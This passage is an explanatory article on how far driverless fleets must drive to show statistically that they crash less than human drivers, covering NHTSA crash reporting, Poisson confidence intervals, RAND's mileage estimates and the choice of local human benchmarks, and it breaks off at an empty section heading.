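# Demonstrating autonomous vehicle safety statistically from accumulated road miles

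## What does it mean to show from road miles that a self-driving car is safe?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do all of the driving, with no person steering, braking or watching the road. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

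Human drivers crash too, so a self-driving car is usually judged by whether it crashes, injures and kills less often than people do over the same distance. The obvious way to find out is to let the cars drive, count the crashes and divide by the miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that this could take from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Much also depends on which miles are counted and what one wants to conclude from them.

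### Whose driving the miles measure

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same levels and defines them in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 2 system, which millions of ordinary cars have, is driver assistance. It can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system drives the car in some circumstances, with a person ready to take over on request. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within certain limits. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can, but nobody has deployed one.

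A Level 4 car is limited to its operating domain (the industry's term is "operational design domain"), which is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather its makers designed it to drive in. This domain can be narrow. For example, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways throughout the period Teoh and colleagues studied, July 2021 to December 2024.

With driver assistance, the crash record reflects both the car and the driver. The same is true of supervised testing, in which Level 4 software drives and a trained operator behind the wheel takes control when a failure looks imminent. Engineers can then reconstruct what the car would have done, as Kalra and Paddock describe, but a reconstruction is weaker evidence than an observed outcome. A supervised mile without a crash may reflect good software or an alert operator, and counting such miles cannot separate the two. Teoh and colleagues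 dealt with part of the problem by attributing a crash to the automation even if the operator took control at the last moment, but no such rule can account for the crashes that operators prevented.

Only driverless miles, those driven with no human driver in the car, show what the car does alone. Waymo calls them "rider-only" miles, though the car often has no rider either. However, some companies have staff who assist or operate the cars remotely, and the federal crash data do not distinguish remote advice from remote control. Strictly speaking, driverless miles therefore measure the whole service, including any remote staff.

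### Where the crash counts come from

Most public knowledge of driverless crashes in the United States comes from the Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in June 2021. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 assistance. The agency has amended the order three times, and the latest amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so it cannot avoid reporting by handing control to a person just before the collision.

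Companies must report a crash involving an automated driving system (Level 3 and above) within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. Crashes with more than about $1,000 of property damage, and some with less, go into a monthly report. Companies that fail to report risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

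NHTSA wrote the order to find defects. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The order therefore provides crash counts but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues could compute crash rates only for Waymo because they found that other operators of Level 4 cars publish very limited figures or none.

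Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the crash narrative, the automation version, and whether the car was inside its operating domain. The last two are important for judging safety from road miles. A software release is a version of the driving software installed on all or part of the fleet. Without knowing which release was driving, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a crash involved the current software or an earlier version.

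The duty to report crashes looks reasonably secure for now. The current order was issued in April 2025 and runs for three years. The Department of Transportation's September 2026 national strategy leaves crash reporting fully in force, according to Fischer (2026) in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. The department's spring 2025 agenda also included a proposed rule that would make most of the order a permanent regulation, according to the law firm Sidley.

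### From a count to a rate

Suppose a fleet has 2 crashes in 1 million driverless miles. Its observed rate is 2 per million miles. Its true rate is what it would average if the same cars drove the same streets indefinitely, and this could be quite different because chance has a large effect on such a small count.

Statisticians usually handle the luck with the Poisson model, in which crashes occur independently at a constant rate per mile. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile and the fleet drives n miles, the expected number of crashes is λn, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

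P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

A fleet whose true crash rate is 2 per million miles could, by chance, have either a spotless or an alarming record after a million miles. It has a 14% chance of no crashes, 27% of one, 27% of two, 18% of three, and 14% of four or more.

A confidence interval reverses this reasoning by starting with the count and finding the rates that could plausibly have produced it. If the true rate were 7.22 crashes per million miles, a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of having 2 or fewer crashes in 1 million miles. If the rate were 0.24, it would have only a 2.5% chance of having 2 or more. The exact 95% interval for 2 crashes in 1 million miles therefore runs from 0.24 to 7.22 per million miles, a thirtyfold range. The 95% describes the method. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times and computed a new interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would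 contain the true rate.

"Exact" means that the calculation uses the Poisson distribution itself. A common shortcut replaces it with the bell-shaped normal distribution, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the expected number of events is above 30. With 2 crashes, the shortcut gives a range from −0.8 to 4.8, even though a crash rate can't be negative. The interval narrows as more crashes are counted, and more miles help only because they bring more crashes. With 20 crashes in 10 million miles, the observed rate is the same as before, but the exact interval shrinks to between 1.22 and 3.09.

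To claim that the cars are safer than human drivers, an analyst needs a human benchmark, the crash involvement rate of the drivers the fleet is compared with. A significance test starts from the hypothesis that the cars are no better than the benchmark, and rejects it only if a crash count as low as the fleet's would be unlikely under that hypothesis. The significance level, often 5%, limits the chance of declaring the cars safer when they are not. If human drivers on the same streets have 4 crashes per million miles, a fleet with the same crash rate would still record 2 or fewer in 24% of million-mile trials. So 2 crashes in a million miles, although half the human rate, is weak evidence that a fleet is safer.

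The opposite error is to miss a real improvement. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the fleet's true rate is half the human rate of 4 crashes per million miles, a trial of 1 million miles has a power of 14%, because only a crash-free run would pass at the 5% level. Over 10 million miles, we would expect 40 crashes from human drivers and 20 from the fleet. Any count up to 29 would then pass, which raises the power to 98%. A small fleet that fails to show a significant advantage may not have driven enough miles.

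This arithmetic depends on three assumptions. The first is a constant rate, meaning that every mile carries the same risk. This is not strictly true, because a rainy junction at night is more dangerous than an empty avenue at noon, but the model still works if the mix of easy and hard miles stays the same. The rate is then an average that applies only to that mix. The second assumption is independence, meaning that one crash does not make another more or less likely. If a single flaw can cause ten crashes in a week, the counts vary far more than the Poisson formula allows and the interval comes out too narrow. The third is that the system and its conditions do not change during the count, or between the count and whatever one wants to predict. All three are hard to meet for driverless fleets, as the later sections on new software, shared faults and new places explain.

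### How rare each outcome is

Crashes range from scraped bumpers to deaths, and the human crash rate falls steeply as severity increases. NHTSA's latest full count by severity covers 2024, when Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles, according to its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The National Safety Council (NSC) also lists the number of vehicles in those crashes. Dividing the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a given severity by miles driven gives the crash involvement rate. This is the natural measure for a fleet because an operator counts its own cars, and a collision between two cars is one crash but two involvements.

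| Worst outcome of the crash | Police-reported crashes, 2024 | Vehicles involved | Vehicles involved per 100 million miles | Average miles per involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4,467,244 | 7,815,000 | 237 | 420,000 |
| Injury | 1,676,700 | 3,074,500 | 93 | 1.1 million |
| Death | 36,297 | 55,620 | 1.7 | 59 million |

An intermediate category, the serious-injury-or-worse crash, covers crashes in which police record at least one person as seriously injured or killed. Waymo gives a human benchmark of 0.21 vehicles in such crashes per million miles, or 21 per 100 million, on surface streets in the cities where it operates. Because this figure is local, it is not directly comparable with the national ones.

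The more familiar statistic is the number of people killed per 100 million miles. In the US, it fell from 3.35 in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024. For 2025, the latest full year, it was 1.10, or about one death every 91 million miles, based on an estimated 36,640 deaths in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 for the same months of 2025. The half-year figures aren't comparable with the full-year rate because the death rate tends to climb later in the year. In 2014, for example, it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to figures in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*.

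Deaths also fit the Poisson model less well than fatal crashes do. One crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent events.

Over 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American driver would be involved, on average, in about 93 injury crashes, enough to estimate a fairly precise rate. It would be involved in only 1.7 fatal crashes on average, with an 18% chance of none, so a record of zero fatal crashes over that distance would not reliably show that a fleet is safer than average. Deaths take the longest to measure for a driverless fleet, even though they are the outcome that official statistics capture best for human drivers. NHTSA counts every fatal crash but only estimates the number of other crashes, and drivers never report many minor ones to police.

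### Fewer crashes so far, fewer in future, safe enough to release

The claim that driverless cars have proved safe may mean that a fleet has crashed less often than its human benchmark over the miles it has driven. Road miles are the right evidence for this claim because it is about the past. Given enough crashes and a fair benchmark, the statistics above can settle it separately for each level of crash severity. The claim is also narrow. Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied, in driverless operation.

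Passengers and city officials mostly care whether the cars will crash less often next year. A confidence interval doesn't answer that directly, because it describes the underlying crash rate for the miles already driven. Applying it to next year means arguing that the next miles will resemble those, with software at least as good and roads no harder. That may well be true, but the argument for it has to rest on evidence other than the crash count.

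Kalra and Paddock distinguish how safe the cars are from how safe they should be before consumers can use them. To decide whether a car is safe enough to release, someone has to choose a standard, such as matching the average driver or a sober and attentive one, and the degree of confidence required. A company must also decide to take the human out of the car before it has any driverless miles with that car. Waymo accordingly describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and bases its judgement of readiness on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Federal regulators have not yet defined "safe enough". Fischer reports that NHTSA is still drafting an advance notice, an early step in US rulemaking, on minimum performance standards for automated driving.

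## Why do estimates of the miles needed run into the billions?

Kalra and Paddock took their human benchmark from 2013, when 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would average about one-seventieth of a death over that distance, so the fleet's record of no deaths was almost no evidence of how deadly its cars were.

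Estimates of how far a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety statistically range from 275 million to 215 billion miles, depending on the claim being tested and how much safer the cars are than human drivers.

### A record with no deaths

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the probability that a mile passes without one. If the miles are independent, a fleet drives n miles without a death with probability R^n. This probability shrinks as the miles add up. Once a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, a clean record is good evidence that the fleet is less deadly than that. For a confidence level C, the condition is

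C = 1 − R^n, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is −2.996. At the human rate, F is 0.0000000109, and ln(R) is almost exactly −F. Dividing ln(1 − C) by ln(R) gives 275 million miles.

Since 2.996 is nearly 3, the number of miles needed is about 3 divided by F. Statisticians call this the rule of three and often use it in reverse. After n miles with no event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For example, 100 million miles without a death shows only that the rate is below about 3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate.

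The number of miles needed depends on the confidence required. It is 64 million at 50% confidence, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, and 422 million at 99%. The number also depends on which events are counted. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) quotes a calculation by Smith that gives only 300 million miles at 99% confidence. Smith counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes, which outnumber deaths. For crashes of every kind, Smith's figure was 725,000 miles.

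The latest death rates hardly change the result. At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 272 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the figure to 294 million. But first-half rates are usually lower than full-year rates, so 272 million is the better figure for now.

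The safer a fleet must be shown to be, the more miles it has to drive. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, assumes that human drivers cause one death per million hours, or one every 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. The paper concludes that a fleet would need 30 million miles to show that it matches human drivers, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. These distances are too short for 95% confidence, because a fleet with the assumed human death rate would have a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, both figures should be about three times as large.

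A fleet that is only somewhat safer than human drivers is also unlikely to drive 275 million miles without a death. If its death rate is 20% below the human rate, the chance is 9%. At 50% below, the chance is 22%, and even at 90% below it is only 74%. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat 275 million miles as a lower bound and then consider the case in which deaths occur.

### Measuring the death rate itself

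Suppose a fleet has x deaths in n miles, for an estimated rate of x/n. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its expected value. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 1.96√x deaths either side of x, which is 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate.

Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. A margin of 5% would require 1,537 deaths and 141 billion miles.

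Measuring a fleet's death rate to a given precision takes more miles if the fleet is safer, because deaths accumulate more slowly. If the rate were a tenth of the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 88 billion miles. But few people need to know such a low rate so precisely. They mostly want to know whether it is lower than the human rate, and showing that takes fewer miles as the cars get safer.

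### Showing that the cars beat human drivers

Call the human rate H and the fleet's true rate λ. The test declares the fleet safer if the upper confidence limit on its rate is below H. Because the test looks for a difference in one direction only, the multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96:

(x + 1.645√x) / n < H

The fleet's expected number of deaths is λn. Putting this in place of x and solving for n gives

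n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

If the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 5 billion miles.

This calculation assumes that the fleet has exactly its expected number of deaths. About half the time it will have more, and then it will fail the test, so 5 billion miles gives a statistical power of only 50%. To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock add 0.842 to the 1.645, which increases the requirement to 11 billion miles. If the fleet is only 5% safer, the same formula gives 215 billion miles.

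Kalra and Paddock converted these distances into years by imagining 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year. No fleet known to them was that large. Their main results, with the years in brackets, were:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
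|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a record with no events | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

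The fleet would need about 225 years to drive the 5 billion miles in that version of the last test, and nearly 10,000 years to drive the 215 billion miles needed to show a 5% improvement.

### Why the size of the improvement matters most

If A is the improvement over human drivers, written as a fraction, then λ = (1 − A)H. At 80% power, the formula becomes

n = 6.18 × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

Rarer events require more miles because the event's rate, H, is in the denominator. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they require about one-seventieth of the miles. Using reported crashes instead of deaths cuts the miles by a factor of 174.

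The number of miles needed depends strongly on how much safer the fleet is than human drivers. Suppose a fleet drives far enough that human drivers would have caused 100 deaths. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 10, the square root of 100. A fleet that is 50% safer would have about 50 deaths, a much larger difference than chance would usually produce. A fleet that is 5% safer would have about 95, which chance could easily explain. Driving four times as far quadruples the difference in deaths but only doubles the random variation. For small improvements, detecting one half as large therefore takes about four times as many miles.

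The number of miles also depends on how demanding the claim is. Kalra and Paddock note that society might accept cars that are at worst slightly more dangerous than human drivers, if it expected them to be safer. A non-inferiority test would then be enough, since it only has to rule out a death rate above some limit. Suppose the limit is 20% above the human rate and the cars are in fact 20% safer. The gap to detect is then 40% of the human rate instead of 20%, and the same formula gives about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

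### Where the approximation fails

All formulas containing 1.96 or 1.645 use the normal approximation to the Poisson distribution. This approximation is very inaccurate for a fleet much safer than human drivers, which is the case where it might be feasible to drive the miles needed.

For a fleet that is 90% safer, the formula gives about 70 million miles. This can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths at all needs 275 million. Average human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering 70 million miles without a death, so doing so would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer.

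The margin of error depends on the observed number of deaths, x. If x is zero, 1.645√x is also zero, and so is the upper limit on the death rate. A fleet would therefore pass the test after a single mile without a death.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) has the same flaw in one of its comparisons. It gives the classical method's requirement as 243 million miles with one death, fewer than the 275 million needed with none. But one death in 243 million miles gives an exact 95% upper bound of 1.95 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

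An exact test avoids this problem. First choose the largest number of deaths that the fleet may have and still pass. Then find the distance at which human drivers would have only a 5% chance of doing that well. If the test allows one death, that distance is the one over which human drivers would cause 4.74 deaths on average:

e^(−4.74) × (1 + 4.74) ≈ 0.05

If a test allows at most one death, a fleet must drive 435 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet that is 90% safer than human drivers would average 0.474 deaths over that distance and pass 92% of the time, so the test has 92% power. Allowing no deaths would shorten the test to 275 million miles but reduce its power to 74%.

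Repeating the calculation for other improvements gives the shortest distance at which the exact test has at least 80% power:

| True improvement in the death rate | Miles by the normal approximation | Miles by the exact test | Most deaths allowed | Power of the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 222 billion | about 2,340 | 80% |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | 121 | 80% |
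| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 | 82% |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 | 87% |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 | 92% |

The approximation in Kalra and Paddock's 80%-power formula is reliable for improvements of up to about 31%, by their own threshold of 30 expected events. Their headline figures of 11 billion and 215 billion miles are therefore about right, or if anything slightly too low. Beyond 31%, the formula's estimates become far too low.

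Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, also objects to the normal approximation but concludes the opposite, that the earlier estimates were much too high. Young calculates that fleets in the United States and China would need to drive millions of miles. A fleet in Sweden, where human drivers have far fewer fatal crashes per mile, would need to drive 1.9 billion.

Young is right about the approximation, but correcting it raises the number of miles in every row of the table. The lower figures seem to come mainly from Young asking how many miles would be enough if a fleet had between zero and ten fatal crashes, with the aim of validating "Vision Zero", the goal of eliminating road deaths. The RAND estimate of 5 billion miles, which Young cites for comparison, is instead for a fleet that is only 20% safer and would have about 43 deaths over that distance. For a fleet with no deaths,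 RAND's formula also gives hundreds of millions of miles.

All these calculations assume a single test at a distance chosen in advance. If a company tested its record every month and stopped as soon as it passed, it would have more than a 5% chance of wrongly declaring its cars safer. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks beforehand and evaluates an outcome only once a power analysis indicates that a difference may be detectable. It doesn't yet report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles.

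### The human rate is uncertain too

Kalra and Paddock call their own results optimistic because they treat the human rate as a known constant. They note that the deaths in any one year are only an estimate of the underlying risk. Many injuries and crashes also go unreported, and allowing for them would raise the human rates from 77 to about 103 injuries and from 190 to about 382 crashes per 100 million miles. The human rate also changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend a test that treats both the human and autonomous rates as uncertain, which would require still more miles.

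The first of these matters little when the benchmark covers a lot of driving. Waymo varied the number of human miles in one of its comparisons and found that the confidence interval barely changed beyond 100 million miles, a tiny fraction of what Americans drive in a year.

Changes in the death rate over time are a bigger problem. According to NHTSA, the rate was 1.08 per 100 million miles in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell back to 1.10 in 2025. A fleet with a steady rate of 1.10 would have been 20% safer than the human drivers of 2021, but no safer than those of 2025. The human rate can thus shift within a few years by as much as the improvement one is trying to detect. If a fleet takes decades to collect its miles, the comparison needs a human rate that covers the same years.

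The rate also varies from place to place. Kalra and Paddock used national figures because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere. A robotaxi that stays within a few cities needs a local benchmark, which can considerably change the number of miles needed.

### What the fleets of 2026 can show

Driverless fleets have grown far beyond the hypothetical 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study. Waymo has about 4,000, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). When Waymo announced its results up to about 170 million miles, it said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. That is over 200 million miles a year, between nine and ten times as many as the RAND fleet would drive.

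At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months instead of 12.5 years. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, within a week's driving of the 272 million needed at the 2025 death rate. That threshold applies only to a record with no deaths, and a later section looks at Waymo's actual record. Without further growth, Waymo would reach 435 million miles, enough to test for a 90% improvement, in about April 2027.

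Smaller improvements would take much longer to confirm. At 4 million miles a week, confirming a 50% improvement with the exact test would take almost 9 years, a 20% improvement about 60 years, and a 5% improvement more than 1,000 years.

Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If each drove about 1,000 miles a week, roughly what the current figures imply, they would cover about a billion miles a year. Testing for a 50% reduction in the death rate would then take under two years and a 20% reduction about 12 years, but a 5% reduction would still take more than two centuries.

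Other companies are well behind. Tesla said in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not say whether this included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). In 2016 Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. This remains true of deaths, since human drivers would cause only 0.1 over that distance, but it was too pessimistic about injuries. At RAND's rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, 10 million driverless miles would give about an 80% chance of showing that a fleet with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers has a lower injury rate.

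The most outdated part of the RAND report is its pessimism about injuries and crashes. It said that showing a difference would be impractical unless the cars were at least 25% better than human drivers. Waymo's total mileage now exceeds every injury and crash figure in RAND's table. For deaths, the report concluded that test-driving could not demonstrate safety to any plausible standard, even with perfect cars. Fleets can now drive enough miles to show a large reduction in deaths, but still not a small one.

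*Driving to Safety* concluded that companies cannot show their cars are safe through test driving alone before releasing them to the public, and this still holds. Waymo accumulated most of its miles after release, by running a robotaxi service. To show that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers, a new company today would have to drive at least 272 million miles without a death before launch, and considerably more if its cars were only moderately safer. Kalra and Paddock therefore called for other kinds of evidence, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios, and for rules that regulators can revise as the miles come in.

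## Which human drivers and which crashes should the cars be compared with?

The human crash rate to compare with a driverless fleet's depends on where people are driving and which crashes are counted. People crash far more often per mile in San Francisco than in the country as a whole, and police records leave out many crashes that a robotaxi company would have to report. The same fleet can look more dangerous than human drivers or twice as safe, depending on the benchmark.

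Waymo's own researchers built most of the benchmarks now in use, from public records of crashes and mileage. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) calculates human crash rates for 2022 in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) adjusts these rates for where Waymo's cars drive. The table adds the papers' choices one at a time for San Francisco and compares a hypothetical fleet with 4 police-reported crashes per million miles with each resulting benchmark.

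| Human benchmark | Vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles | How the hypothetical fleet looks |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all vehicles and roads | 3.29 | 22% worse |
| San Francisco County, all vehicles and roads | 4.24 | 6% better |
| The same, passenger vehicles only | 4.39 | 9% better |
| The same, without freeways | 5.86 | 32% better |
| The same, weighted by where Waymo drives | 8.08 | 50% better |

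### National or local drivers

Scanlon and colleagues estimate that drivers on San Francisco's surface streets had 3.3 times as many injury crashes per mile in 2022 as drivers on surface streets nationwide. Los Angeles County was 28% above the national rate, and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, was close to it. A company that moved its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco should therefore expect more crashes per mile even if the cars drove just as well, and they would seem to have got worse if they were compared with the national rate.

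The comparison also depends on where the local benchmark's boundary is drawn. Waymo uses counties. Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used whole urbanized areas because these are easy to define and the government publishes mileage for them. Their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area at the time. Human drivers in that area had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million non-freeway miles in 2022–2024, compared with the 5.86 that Waymo's researchers found for San Francisco County in 2022. Waymo's rate there, which the IIHS team put at 1.56, is 35% below the urbanized-area benchmark but 73% below the county one.

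The human mileage is an estimate. Between 2023 and 2024, the federal figure for the San Francisco area rose from 8.2 to 10.5 billion miles, so the human crash rate fell by 25% even though crashes fell by only 4%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, and found that the increase in mileage did not alter their overall conclusions.

### Freeways in or out

Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so leaving them out raises the human benchmark crash rate. For passenger vehicles, the increase is 19% nationally and 33% in San Francisco. Waymo and the IIHS team leave freeways out because Waymo has driven few miles on them.

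A benchmark that excludes freeways must exclude both freeway crashes and freeway miles. According to Scanlon and colleagues, a 2017 study of Google's self-driving cars left out freeway miles but kept freeway crashes, which by itself makes human drivers look worse than they are. As robotaxis start to use freeways, the benchmark will need to include freeways and other roads in the same proportions as the fleet's miles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, calculates freeway crash rates for this purpose.

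### Weighting by where the fleet drives

Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, and robotaxis go where the customers are. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged these rates, weighting each cell by the miles Waymo had driven in it. If the fleet drives m₁ miles in the first cell, where the human rate is r₁, and so on, then

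benchmark = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 3 in its suburbs, and do 10% of their driving in the centre. Their average for the city is 3.5. The benchmark for a fleet that does 60% of its driving in the centre should be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is a third lower than that of people driving in the same places, even though it is 14% higher than the city average.

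Over Waymo's first 21.9 million driverless miles in the three areas, the weighting raised the human rate of injury crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles. It raised the rate of serious-injury-or-worse crashes by 47% in San Francisco and 20% in Phoenix but made no clear difference in Los Angeles. Fatal crashes were too rare to estimate the effect reliably in any of the three areas.

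The adjustment mostly helps Waymo now, but it has also counted against the company. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in and around the Sunset, a neighbourhood where people crash less than in the rest of the city, so the weighting lowered the benchmark at that time. Chen and colleagues call their benchmark "dynamic" because it changes when the fleet's driving changes.

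The time of day matters too. Waymo drove 40% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for human drivers. Adjusting for the hour alone raised the human rate there by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for crashes in which an airbag deployed. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for place and hour together because the road-by-road mileage data were yearly averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later filled this gap with a new source of mileage data (*Do time of day and day of week matter*). Waymo (2026) has since compared 127 million of its miles with human driving in the same places, on the same weekdays and at the same hours. Just over half of the injury crashes its cars avoided, relative to that benchmark, would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

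Weather is harder to match because Waymo's cars stop operating in the heaviest fog and rain, and nobody records how many miles people drive in those conditions.

### Human crashes that nobody reports

A robotaxi company must report even minor crashes to the regulator, but human drivers often exchange details and leave. A 2023 NHTSA study by Blincoe and colleagues estimated that drivers do not report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to police. If police records contain 68% of human injury crashes, a fleet as safe as human drivers will appear to have 47% more injury crashes than they do.

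Waymo therefore multiplies the human rate for injury crashes by 1.47, which is 1 divided by 0.68. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports would be about 74%. The correction is uncertain because it comes from several sources, including a national telephone survey, and reporting habits differ between cities. Waymo does not include this uncertainty in its confidence intervals.

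For minor crashes, the corrections for underreporting differ too much to be useful. With Blincoe's figures, the national rate for crashes with any damage or injury is 8.9 per million miles on surface streets, while a study that recorded volunteers' driving with cameras and sensors implies 19.8. In San Francisco, the two methods give 10.5 and 17.6, but a study of human ride-hail drivers there found 64.9, probably because it counted lighter contacts. Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to prefer severe outcomes, such as airbag deployments and serious injuries, because people are more likely to report them, although they take more miles to measure.

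Even serious injuries can be missing from police records. When San Francisco's health department checked hospital records, it found no police report for 28% of severely injured pedestrians and 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants. Waymo does not correct its serious-injury or airbag benchmarks for missing reports, so they are probably too low, which would make its cars look less safe relative to human drivers than they are.

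### Would a reasonable person have called the police?

Researchers can also remove trivial crashes from the fleet's count instead of adding missing ones to the human count. Teoh and colleagues read the written account of every Level 4 crash that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. This test accounts for both minor damage and people's reluctance to report crashes.

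The team began with 1,692 records and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They excluded incidents on private property, incidents with a person driving, and events that were not crashes, such as running over small debris. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged 80 reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. They counted every crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, but a tow alone was not enough, because a light knock to a sensor can immobilize a robotaxi. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each classification, and all three discussed any case without that agreement.

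The result depends largely on these judgements. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, over about 50 million miles. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human benchmark of 4.06. Counting only the 64 that the team judged reportable or possibly reportable gives 1.28, which is 68% below the benchmark. Counting only the 25 clear cases would put the rate 88% below the benchmark. The team chose the middle figure, which was cautious because they could have left out the doubtful cases.

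As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at how often the company's report mentioned police involvement. They found it in 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes rather than too few. That is not clear, because by these percentages the police were involved in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. On the other hand, people may call the police about a scratch caused by a robotaxi when they would ignore the same scratch if a neighbour had caused it.

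The team considers this method unsustainable as fleets grow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a more automated approach, in which a language model extracts the crash type from each account. The paper also uses a stricter and a looser definition of a police-reportable crash to show how much the definition matters. It compares the mix of crash types instead of crashes per mile, so it can cover companies that do not publish their mileage, but it cannot show whether their cars crash less often than human drivers do.

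### Crashes or crashed vehicles

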